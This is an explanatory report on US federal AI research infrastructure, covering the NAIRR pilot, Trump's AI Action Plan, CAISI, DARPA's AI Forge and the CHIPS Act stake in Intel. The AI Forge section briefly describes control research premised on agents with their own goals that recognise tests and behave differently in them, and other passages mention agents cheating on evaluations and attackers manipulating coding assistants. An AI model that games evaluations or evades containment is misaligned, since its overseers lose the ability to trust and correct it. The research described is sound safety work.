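# Public AI research infrastructure from Biden to Trump: NAIRR, the CHIPS Act and the Genesis Mission

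## What is the National AI Research Resource, and how did it outlast the order that launched it?

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US government programme through which American researchers and teachers can request computing power, data, AI models and training. It is the part of federal support for AI research aimed most directly at universities. The government also subsidises chip factories and pays universities to study how AI systems work. Much of this support took shape under President Joe Biden and passed in January 2025 to President Donald Trump, who had promised to cancel Biden's main order on AI.

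Universities need help because compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, is expensive. The specialised chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and large technology companies buy them by the hundred thousand. A professor with an ordinary grant can afford a handful. Academic researchers therefore can't run many experiments on large models, including experiments on how those models fail, unless somebody lends them the machines.

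Three parts of the government matter here. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds most basic computer science research at universities and, according to its fact sheet *AI Impacts*, supplies roughly a quarter of federal support for AI research there. The Department of Energy (DOE) owns 17 national laboratories and the government's largest scientific supercomputers. The Commerce Department deals with industry. It pays out the chip subsidies of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and houses the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards and tests.

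A president can direct federal agencies through an executive order, a written instruction that needs no vote in Congress, provides no new money, and lasts only until a later president revokes it. Congress can create or approve a programme through a law called an authorization, which often limits what the programme may cost. It provides the money through a separate law, called an appropriation, for each fiscal year (fiscal year 2027 began in October 2026). NAIRR has operated for almost three years on the National Science Foundation's general appropriations and on donations. An executive order supported it for only the first of those years, and it has never had its own authorization.

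### From a defence bill to a pilot

The idea for NAIRR predates Biden's presidency. The office of Senator Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat who has sponsored much of the legislation, traces it to the National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory panel, and to Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, passed as part of the annual defence bill, required NSF and the White House science office to convene a task force and draw up a plan. Trump, then in his first term, vetoed the bill in December 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI. He objected that it did not address the legal protections of social media companies and that it would rename military bases. Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021.

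The task force had twelve experts, four each from government, universities and private organisations. In its final report of January 2023, it estimated that a full NAIRR would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Of that, $2.25 billion was for the resources, mainly computers. The task force budgeted another $55 million to $65 million a year for an operating organisation to coordinate the resources, maintain a web portal, and train and support users. It also suggested that the government begin with a pilot.

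Congress did not appropriate the $2.6 billion, but in October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, which gave NSF 90 days to launch a NAIRR pilot. NSF met the deadline in January 2024. Axios (2024) reported that the pilot was planned to last two years.

### How the pilot works

NSF pooled existing machines and services for NAIRR instead of building a new supercomputer, and it asked others to contribute more. By early 2026 the partners included 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies, nonprofits and foundations. NSF brought in university supercomputers it already funded, such as Delta in Illinois and Frontera in Texas. DOE gave time on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and on experimental AI hardware at Argonne. NASA offered datasets, and the National Institutes of Health offered biomedical data and secure places to analyse it.

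The companies' pledges, listed by NSF, vary widely in size. Nvidia promised $30 million in support, $24 million of it as time on its cloud computing service, and Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits. The cloud company Voltage Park offered a million hours on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, which is enough to run about 114 of them continuously for a year. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and the social effects of AI. Anthropic offered ten climate researchers access to its Claude model. These sums help a university group but are small for the donors, and the pledges don't commit any company beyond the pilot.

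Researchers and teachers at US institutions apply by choosing a machine or service from the catalogue on the pilot's website and submitting a request. Nonprofits and small businesses can apply too. NSF pays separate teams to operate the pilot. They manage the review, match successful requests to a provider, set up the accounts and answer questions afterwards. Awards provide computer time or access to a service, but don't cover salaries or other costs. In the first round, in May 2024, NSF and DOE chose 35 projects. Of these, 27 received time on NSF-funded machines and eight on DOE's, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). The same day, the agencies opened applications for the resources that companies had donated.

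A Cornell University project called KnotGym went through this process. To test how well AI systems understand and handle physical objects, the researchers built a 3D simulation in which a model receives images of a rope and has to untie the knot, tie one, or turn one knot into another. NAIRR gave the group a "startup" allocation of supercomputer time, which they used to train and test several kinds of AI system. The systems did well at simple untying but got worse as the knots grew more complex. The group presented the work in 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences.

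One much better-known recipient, David Baker of the University of Washington, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. He received 5,000 hours on the Lonestar system in Texas to train models of how antibodies and other proteins interact, as Bates reported for NSF in *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. Southern Oregon University, which has few computers of its own, used the pilot to teach undergraduates basic machine learning. NSF chose all these cases for its own publicity, so they are a poor guide to the typical project.

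### After the revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The pilot continued, as an NSF spokesman confirmed that year, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. This was mostly because the order had given NSF a task with a deadline, and NSF had finished it a year before the revocation. After that, the pilot depended on NSF's general legal power to support scientific computing, money that Congress had already appropriated to the agency, and arrangements with the partners, none of which the revocation changed.

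That explains how NAIRR could survive, but the new administration also had to want it, or at least tolerate it. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed another order telling his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order and get rid of whatever stood in the way of American leadership in AI. NAIRR was an obvious candidate for review because its Biden-era sponsors had described it in the language of responsible AI and diversity, but it survived. In its fiscal year 2026 budget request, NSF promised to "continue to support" the pilot and presented it as a means to Trump's own AI goals.

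The administration made its endorsement explicit in July 2025 in the AI Action Plan, its list of recommended AI policies. The plan recommends working with leading technology companies to give researchers more access to private-sector computing, models, data and software through the NAIRR pilot. It also recommends building a "lean and sustainable" organisation to operate NAIRR over the long term.

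NSF acted on the second within weeks. In September 2025 it published *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a call for proposals to run a NAIRR Operations Center, with up to $35 million over five years for a single winner. On 1 September 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it had won, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. Dan Stanzione, who directs the Texas center, sat on the task force that designed NAIRR.

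The $35 million award and the task force's $2.6 billion cover different things, so the ratio between them, about 1 percent, is not Washington's share of the total cost. The award pays for staff, a new web portal, training, outreach and coordination. NSF ruled out spending it on research projects, on buying or operating the computers that researchers use, or on competitions to select new resources. The computers come from other budgets or donors. The largest public addition is Horizon, a machine planned for the Texas center, which NSF expected to have a hundred times the AI computing capability of Frontera.

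A fairer comparison is with the $55 million to $65 million a year that the task force wanted for the operating organisation alone. The new center will get an average of $7 million a year, about an eighth of the lower figure. Even this exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the teams that now handle requests and user support have separate funding and will keep doing that work at first. NSF has funded an organisation to run the national resource, but Congress has not appropriated the $2.25 billion for the resources themselves.

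The center must deliver a detailed plan to NSF within three months and a new portal within a year. It has two years to take over the pilot's remaining operations as NSF directs, and NSF will then review its performance. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* describes NAIRR, which was due to expire in January 2026, as becoming a permanent part of NSF's work. NSF is more cautious. Its terms make funding after the start depend on performance, NAIRR's priorities and whether money is available.

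NSF also wants the center to connect NAIRR with three newer programmes. State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs will bring together universities, state governments, companies and philanthropists to provide computing and training closer to users. Integrated Data Systems and Services supports national data infrastructure for AI research. Unlocking Dataset Value for AI-Enabled Scientific Discovery is meant to make existing scientific datasets more useful. A deputy director of the new center has said the center's work aligns with the Genesis Mission, Trump's programme on AI for science.

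### Who uses it, and what it is for

NSF and its partners have published several counts of NAIRR's users, which differ because they have different dates and units. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* gives the early 2026 figure, and *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026), the San Diego center's announcement, gives the largest.

| Date of count | Number | What it counts | Source |
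|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 35 | Projects in the first round | Department of Energy |
| Late 2024 | More than 150 | Awards of resources | Bates |
| Mid-2025 | More than 400 | Research teams and educators | NSF |
| Early 2026 | More than 600 | Research teams, with 6,000 students counted separately | NSF |
| September 2026 | More than 800 | Research projects | NSF |
| September 2026 | About 900 | Research teams and educators | Bruch |

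NSF uses "teams" and "projects" interchangeably for the figure of 600. The two counts from September 2026 probably differ because the higher one includes teachers who use NAIRR in their classes. On a consistent count, the number of research teams and educators more than doubled between mid-2025 and mid-2026, and most of NAIRR's users arrived after Biden had left office. The counts are weaker evidence of scale, since a small trial allocation counts as much as a large one, and they are no evidence of scientific results. NSF has asked the new center to work on better measures, and suggests patents, startups, and the share of papers at top AI conferences that acknowledge NAIRR.

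The official purpose has changed less than the language around it. The task force set four goals in 2023: spur innovation, increase the diversity of talent, improve capacity, and advance trustworthy AI. NSF's four goals in 2026 still include innovation and capacity, but NSF has replaced diversity with expanding the AI workforce, and trustworthy AI with "AI interpretability, security and trust". Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model.

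In 2024 officials talked about democratising access and hoped to reach underrepresented groups, among others. The 2026 material focuses on competitiveness and the global AI race. It still includes a promise of access regardless of geography, and it gives more attention to startups and small businesses, which were eligible from the start. The projects look similar to the earlier ones. Work on agricultural pests featured in the first round of 2024 and again among NSF's highlights for 2026. One of the newer projects examines how attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code. NSF's list of contributions still includes OpenAI's offer of up to $250,000 in access for historically Black colleges and minority-serving institutions.

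While NAIRR continued, NSF cut some of its other AI research. From April 2025, it cancelled many grants that the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, considered too focused on diversity. Government Executive found that the cancelled grants included work on deepfake detection, which had been a selling point of NAIRR's first round.

### Money and law

NAIRR's weakest point is the National Science Foundation (NSF), the agency that runs it. For fiscal year 2026, Trump asked Congress to give NSF $3.9 billion, a cut of 56.9 percent from the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. The request for 2027 is $3.96 billion, not counting $900 million for an Antarctic icebreaker, according to NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). The American Institute of Physics calculated that this would be a 54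 percent cut and that NSF would make 2,100 research grants in 2027, compared with 5,800 in 2025. Such a cut would hurt NAIRR even if the program itself were left alone, because computer time is of little use to a professor without a grant to pay the students who would use it.

Congress has so far refused to cut NSF's budget as deeply as Trump requested. It gave the agency $8.75 billion for 2026, more than twice the request and only 3 percent less than in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026) reports that the House subcommittee in charge of NSF's budget proposed $7 billion for 2027 in April 2026. That would be a 20 percent cut, much smaller than the one Trump wanted.

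The requests also spare AI from the cuts. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of the 2026 request, allots $655 million to AI, slightly more than the $636 million of 2024, and the 2027 request has exactly the same figure. AI would take up about a sixth of the agency's reduced budget. This is the best argument that the administration means to keep NAIRR, but within the AI total for 2026, the share of the computer science directorate, which houses NAIRR, would fall from $342 million to $285 million. The chapter has no separate figure for NAIRR, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money would reach it.

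NAIRR would be more secure if it had its own law, and members of both parties have been trying to pass one since July 2023. The CREATE AI Act cleared committees in both chambers in the last Congress but went no further. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced it in the House in March 2025, and a bipartisan group of four senators reintroduced it in the Senate in April 2026. Among them, Cory Booker argued that without such a resource a few large companies would shape the future of AI research, and Todd Young stressed competition with China.

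The sponsors have made the bill easier to vote for by reducing its cost. MeriTalk reported in 2025 that the House version would rely on donations from agencies and industry instead of new federal funding, at a time when the administration was cutting budgets. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), which went before the committee in June 2026, specifies no funding amount. It would have NSF seek in-kind contributions, allow other agencies to provide resources or funding, and let NSF charge some users fees as long as a free tier remains. The Senate version, U.S. Congress' *CREATE AI Act* (2026), takes much the same approach and also specifies no amount. It would let NSF keep the fees and spend them on NAIRR without a further appropriation.

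On the same day, the House committee also approved a more generous bill, the NSF AI Education Act, which authorizes $1.055 billion a year from 2027, according to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). The bill sets a funding target, but appropriators would still have to provide the money.

The House and Senate texts differ more on whether NSF must establish NAIRR than on money. The Senate text would require NSF to establish it within a year. The House committee's text would require it only if NSF's director judges the pilot a success, and identifies that pilot as the one launched under Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked. A director who opposed NAIRR could therefore legally let it lapse under the House version. Under either version, NAIRR could be left with little beyond donated computer time if Congress provided little money.

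The committee approved the House bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026. In early September, LegiScan's bill tracker *US HB2385* still showed that vote as the latest action, with no vote by the full House. Both chambers would have to pass the same text, and Trump would have to sign it, before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Otherwise the bill expires and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

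## What did Trump's AI Action Plan promise for research on interpretability and evaluations?

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 covers NAIRR among many other topics, and two of its passages concern research on how AI systems work and how to test them.

Interpretability researchers try to find out why a model produces a given output. They might discover, for example, that a model that accurately detects pneumonia in chest X-rays relies partly on a label showing which hospital took the image, and so will do worse at a new hospital. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when its input is unusual or someone is trying to fool it. A car's vision system that misreads a stop sign because of a few stickers is not robust. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves. A tester might give a model a set of deliberately vulnerable computers and count how many it breaks into.

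### What the plan asks for

In a January 2025 order, Trump called for the plan and told his advisers to review Biden's AI policies. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led the writing of the plan and oversees its implementation, according to the House Science Committee's hearing briefing, *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026). The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in the plan.

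The plan has no legal force of its own. Agencies can legally ignore its recommendations, and can follow them only with powers and money they already have. Trump signed three binding executive orders on the day of the plan's release, but they dealt with AI exports, permits for data centres and ideological neutrality in the models that agencies buy.

The passage on interpretability, control and robustness in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says that developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes the model's behaviour hard to predict and hard to rely on in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The passage on evaluations presents them as a way to measure reliability and suggests that regulators might eventually use them in applying existing law. The two passages contain eight recommendations in total. The bodies they name include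 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the military, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing group in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

| Passage | Recommended action | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, control and robustness | Launch a technology development programme | DARPA, with CAISI and NSF |
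| | Make these topics a priority in the next National AI R&D Strategic Plan | OSTP |
| | Hold a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control and security flaws | Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, CAISI, NSF and academic partners |
| Evaluations | Publish guidelines for agencies that evaluate their own AI systems | NIST, including CAISI |
| | Support the science of measuring and evaluating models | NIST, DOE, NSF and other science agencies |
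| | Bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year | CAISI |
| | Invest in testbeds where researchers can try out AI systems in fields such as farming, transport and health care | DOE and NSF |
| | Convene the NIST AI Consortium to develop new measurement methods | Commerce Department |

None of the eight comes with a budget or a completion date, and the only timing given is how often the meetings should be held. A separate part of the plan gives CAISI the lead in evaluating the most advanced models for national security risks, such as help with making chemical or biological weapons.

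### What carried over from Biden

Little of this was new. Biden's National AI R&D Strategic Plan of May 2023 set out what federal agencies should research. Its nine strategies included ensuring that AI systems are safe and secure, measuring and evaluating them through standards and benchmarks, and developing shared datasets and environments for training and testing. Executive Order 14110 gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines on evaluating AI, and gave DOE the same time to plan evaluation tools and testbeds. The hackathon had a precedent in August 2023, when the Biden White House backed a public event at a hacker conference where participants tried to make chatbots misbehave. DARPA started its own research programme on explaining AI decisions in 2017.

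Other topics in Biden's policies disappeared. The 2023 plan devoted one strategy to the ethical, legal and social implications of AI and another to international research collaboration, and Order 14110 promoted research on technology that protects privacy. Neither of the two passages in Trump's plan mentions bias, ethics or privacy. Elsewhere in the plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. The plan also doesn't require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government, as the order did.

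The stated reason for the research changed too. Biden's documents treated trustworthy AI largely as a way to protect the public while gaining the technology's benefits. The Action Plan treats poorly understood models as a problem mainly because the military and other users can't depend on them. Much of the technical work is the same either way, since a method for tracing a model's errors works regardless of why it is used. But a study of why a hiring model rejects older applicants would have fitted easily into the 2023 plan, while under the new one researchers would have to justify it as a by-product.

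Some outside groups had asked for such a change. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, urged the government in its *Comments to OSTP and NITRD* (2025) to revisit all nine strategies so that they aimed to enable success as well as avoid failure.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration created CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, a month before the Action Plan, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and gave it a new list of tasks. He didn't need a vote in Congress because the executive branch had created the institute.

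CAISI still does the core of the earlier work, which is signing voluntary agreements with AI companies, testing their models and helping NIST write guidelines. Its evaluations concentrate on what Lutnick called demonstrable risks, mainly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also looks for backdoors and foreign influence in rival countries' models, compares their capabilities with those of American models, and represents the United States against foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome.

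Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" as a sign of bipartisan support. Carvao (2025), at Harvard, thought the emphasis had shifted from safety to secure innovation. He found Lutnick's statement somewhat contradictory because it promised that the center would uphold national security standards without letting standards limit innovators. The center's list of tasks supports both readings, since it still includes the tests most relevant to catastrophic misuse but also includes promoting American industry.

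By October 2026 the center had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump began to call AI "super intelligence". The tasks listed on its website, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are essentially those of June 2025 with "SI" in place of "AI".

The more serious changes in 2026 were to the center's staff and independence. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

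The center also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems were performing. Members of Congress began asking why in August, and it had still not resumed in early November, according to ABC News. Its website features an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026 that anyone can download, and a blog post on how AI agents cheat on evaluations.

In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the center's staff had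 been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Neither group can point to an altered or suppressed finding, but outsiders could not easily notice one while the center publishes nothing. Any political influence would matter more now than in 2025 because the center has a role in the administration's framework for testing advanced models before release. In September 2026, Trump asked AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration has not said how it will check that they do.

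Congress could make the center more secure through legislation. In 2024 the House Science Committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have authorized a similar center, but the bill did not become law. In June 2026 the committee voted on a newer bill in the same field, the AI Security and Innovation Act.

### AI Forge

The DARPA programme, AI Forge, is the clearest result of the plan's passage on interpretability. DARPA runs it jointly with NSF, in collaboration with CAISI. In January 2026 the organisers held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The resulting research agenda, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), came out on 1 June and sets out 15 problems for university teams, five each on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack).

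Many current interpretability methods show only that some feature of the input mattered to a decision. DARPA wants methods that identify which mechanism inside the model caused the decision and predict how that mechanism will behave under stress. Another of its research problems is how to find the cause of a failure when an AI agent, a system that takes many steps by itself, fails only after a long series of actions and investigators can't see inside the model. DARPA also wants to automate explanations, but warns that an automated system could write fluent explanations that are false, and that operators would trust them.

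DARPA uses "control" to mean techniques for building systems that reliably carry out human intent. AI safety researchers often use the word more narrowly, for precautions that hold even if the model is working against its operators. AI Forge covers both. One problem is to build models that recognise the limits of their competence and stop to ask for guidance when the stakes are high. Another is to build secure sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what an agent can do, and DARPA tells researchers to assume that the agent inside may have goals of its own. The agenda also includes evaluations, because capable agents can learn to recognise a test and behave differently in it.

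DARPA justifies the spending by arguing that companies neglect these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. This is more convincing for research on how an agent might leak secrets between levels of classification, which few companies have a reason to study, than for interpretability, where Anthropic and Google DeepMind already have teams. AI Forge also promises universities access to the largest models and the computers to run them.

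The programme had made little progress by the autumn. Universities had until 22 June to describe what they could contribute, and a nonprofit, Riverside Research, administers the forum through which they apply. The next steps were a call for abstracts and a first "Pitch Day", according to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. Griffin (2026) put each project at $750,000 to $3 million in *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*, a post on a vendor's blog. An undated version of the forum's website, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. A version published after CAISI's latest renaming, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, adds AI assurance as a fourth research area. DARPA had said it would revisit the agenda every six months.

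### The missing strategic plan

One of the Action Plan's three recommendations on interpretability was to give it priority in the new National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which was supposed to carry these priorities across the whole government. OSTP asked the public in April 2025 how to rewrite Biden's version, and comments closed that May. The official notice, NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*, describes a plan for the next three to five years. In August 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that OSTP still owed an AI plan, apparently this one, and OSTP does not seem to have published it since.

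Agencies have received other guidance since the Action Plan. A September 2025 White House memo put AI and quantum computing at the top of the government's research priorities for fiscal year 2027, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum directing defence and intelligence agencies to ensure that the AI systems they field are robust, steerable and controllable, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Unlike the Action Plan, the memorandum is an instruction. It should increase demand for the research, though it doesn't specify how to build such systems.

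NSF is also funding models that interpretability researchers can look inside. This requires a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which companies usually keep secret. NSF is contributing $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million, to a project in which the Allen Institute for AI will build fully open models for science. NSF's share is more than seven times CAISI's annual budget.

For the remaining recommendations, it is unclear whether agencies have held the hackathon or the twice-yearly meetings, or how much DOE and NSF have spent on the testbeds. The Wilson Center found that by late August 2026 there had been publicly verifiable progress on a majority of the plan's 103 recommendations. That is a modest standard, since the responses it lists include requests for information as well as grants and finished evaluations.

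### Praise for the priorities, doubts about the money

Groups that worry about AI risks liked more of the plan than its talk of winning a race might suggest. ARI's *Seven Key Features of Trump’s AI Plan* described a call for "major investment" in interpretability, control and robustness as central to the plan, and many of the plan's provisions as part of an emerging bipartisan consensus. ARI was right that the plan made this research a priority, but "major investment" was a generous description of a passage with no dollar figure. ARI objected to other parts of the plan, including the proposal to limit funding for states with "onerous" AI regulations.

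In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, Raj Korpan argued that the plan gives NSF sweeping duties, including testbeds and research on trustworthy, interpretable AI, while the administration guts the agency. The administration's budget requests spare AI from the cuts, which partly addresses his concern. But Kratsios told lawmakers in July 2026 that overall federal funding for science would fall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). Such cuts could also weaken AI Forge, since its university teams rely on NSF's other programmes.

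## How did CHIPS Act grants to Intel become a federal shareholding?

Nearly all AI chips, including the GPUs that NAIRR lends to researchers, come from a few very advanced factories. Nvidia designs its chips but relies on other companies, mainly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), to make them. TSMC's most advanced plants are in Taiwan, which China claims, and a war or blockade there could cut off AI hardware to American companies and universities. Intel is the only company that both develops and manufactures leading-edge processors in the United States, according to its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan. It largely missed the AI boom and lost about $19 billion in 2024, so it matters to AI mostly for the factories it could run for other chip designers.

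The CHIPS Act gave the Commerce Department $39 billion for factories and equipment and $11 billion for research, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Congress had authorized both programmes in the same defence bill that created the NAIRR task force, but did not fund them until 2022.

### How the grants worked under Biden

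Commerce signed a contract with each company that won a grant. The contract divided the company's project into milestones, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or reaching a minimum level of production, and Commerce paid part of the grant each time the company proved it had reached one. A company could miss the expected date for a milestone without penalty, but it lost the payment for that milestone if it also missed a later deadline. If it failed to finish the project by a final "clawback" date, Commerce could demand back money it had already paid.

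The contracts for 27 of the 40 projects that Commerce had funded by July 2025 also had a profit-sharing clause, which required a company to share some of its profits with the government if they rose above a set threshold. GAO found that Commerce used the clause to encourage honest forecasts and didn't expect to make money from it. A company that wants a large grant has a reason to forecast low profits, since a project that looks unprofitable seems to need more help.

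A separate tax credit covered 25 percent of qualified investment in chip factories. Trump's tax law of July 2025 raised it to 35 percent for factories that start construction by the end of 2026.

Intel won more CHIPS money than any other company. In September 2024 the government awarded it up to $3 billion under Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for defence and intelligence agencies. The programme's terms are confidential. In November Intel signed a contract for up to $7.865 billion, covering six projects in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. That contract gave the government no shares. By the end of June 2025, Intel had received $2.2 billion of the contract money and had asked for another $850 million that it said it had earned.

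### Trump's objections

In his address to Congress on 4 March 2025, Trump called the CHIPS Act "a horrible, horrible thing" and told lawmakers they "should get rid of" it. The quotations come from a transcript cited in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026), which opened an Intel shareholder's lawsuit over what followed. Trump also said that the government was giving away "hundreds of billions of dollars", several times what the law provides for chips.

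Congress didn't repeal the law, but Trump could change how Commerce carried it out. On 31 March he signed an executive order that put the CHIPS office under a new unit at Commerce and told that unit to negotiate "much better deals" than Biden's. NSF had already launched NAIRR when Trump revoked the order behind it, but the administration had leverage over Intel because Commerce still held most of the money promised in the company's signed contract. Intel's finance chief had called the contract "ironclad" in December 2024, but by the spring Intel was warning investors that it didn't know when the government would pay.

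In early August, Republican Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas wrote to Intel's chairman about Tan's investments in Chinese companies. He also raised Tan's years running Cadence, a design software company that had just pleaded guilty to illegal sales to a Chinese military university. On 7 August, Trump posted that Tan was "highly CONFLICTED" and "must resign immediately". Tan went to the White House four days later. By Trump's account, he told Tan there that the United States should have 10 percent of Intel, and Tan said he would consider it.

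### The deal of 22 August 2025

Under the agreement Intel announced on 22 August, the government would release $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS grants and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave. In return, Intel would issue 433.3 million new shares to the Commerce Department at $20.47 each. The new shares equaled 9.9 percent of the shares that existed in June.

Intel described the government as a passive owner with no board seat or special right to information. The Commerce Department also agreed to vote its shares as Intel's board recommends, with limited exceptions. This makes it harder for an administration to control the company through its shares, and protects the directors from other shareholders who might want to replace them.

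The government also received a five-year warrant, which gives it the right to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. The government can use the warrant only if Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. The warrant discourages Intel from selling its factories, because a sale would let the government buy a large block of shares, probably well below their market price.

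In exchange, the government gave up most of its means of making Intel build anything. Intel announced that the government would drop the repayment and profit-sharing clauses on the first $2.2 billion. GAO found that Commerce went further and removed every milestone Intel had not yet reached. Under the new terms, Intel's projects would count as complete once it had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs. Commerce decided that Intel had already spent that much, declared all six projects complete and stopped requiring progress reports on the old milestones, leaving only the Secure Enclave obligations in place. A month earlier, Tan had said that Intel was slowing construction in Ohio.

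### Who gained and who paid

The government bought 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, for a total of $8.87 billion, which matches the money released. Intel's stock closed at $24.80 that day, making the shares worth about $10.7 billion, or nearly $1.9 billion more than the government paid.

Trump valued the shares at about $11 billion and wrote on 25 August, "I PAID ZERO FOR INTEL". This is right in that the deal needed no new money. But the government handed over $8.9 billion that it could have kept if Intel had missed its milestones, and it lost the right to reclaim the earlier payments.

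The deal most directly hurt Intel's other shareholders. Someone who owned 1 percent of the company before the deal owned about 0.91 percent afterwards, in return for cash the government had already promised Intel without asking for shares. How much they lost depends on what would have happened otherwise. If Commerce had kept withholding the money, Intel might have faced years of litigation at a time when it badly needed cash. The deal also freed Intel from the milestones, a benefit its critics tend to underrate. By the end of June, Intel had received or requested only about $3 billion of the $7.865 billion, so much of the rest still depended on work it might have delayed or cancelled.

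Intel's stock then rose sharply and fell almost as fast. The government's stake was worth $61 billion at the June 2026 peak, according to Phillips (2026) in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*. In late October the stock had its worst day since 1974, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026).

| Date | Price per share | Value of the government's shares | Source |
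|---|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025, purchase price | $20.47 | $8.87 billion | Intel |
| 22 August 2025, market close | $24.80 | $10.7 billion | Market price |
| 22 June 2026, record close | About $141 | About $61 billion | Phillips |
| 15 July 2026 | $102.99 | $44.6 billion | GAO |
| 27 November 2026 | $57.40 | $24.9 billion | TechSpot |

Even after the fall, the government has a paper gain of about $16 billion. That is a good return for taxpayers, but it is weak evidence that the deal has produced more chip factories.

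The government hasn't been entirely passive either. Before Intel announced a $15 billion sale of new stock in August 2026, Tan called Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who approved of the idea, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's stock sale* (2026). The government didn't buy any of the new stock, so its percentage of the company will shrink. Part of the money is for the delayed Ohio factory, so private investors are now helping to pay for a project the CHIPS grant was supposed to support.

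### Is the stake legal?

Todd Young, the Indiana Republican who also sponsors the Senate's NAIRR bill, drafted the foundation of the CHIPS Act. He said in 2025 that the law was never meant to let the government take a major stake in Intel or any other large company, according to *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies* (Nazzaro, 2026). His view is some evidence of what Congress intended, but a court will look first at the statute's text.

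According to GAO, the law allows three kinds of aid for factories: direct funding, loans and loan guarantees. Buying shares is not among them. It is less clear whether Commerce may give such aid in return for shares. Justice Department lawyers, who represent Commerce in the case described below, say the act explicitly permits this, TechSpot reported, citing the *Daily Journal*, a legal newspaper. When Intel announced the deal, it warned investors that a court, Congress or the executive branch could later find all or part of the transaction unauthorised or void.

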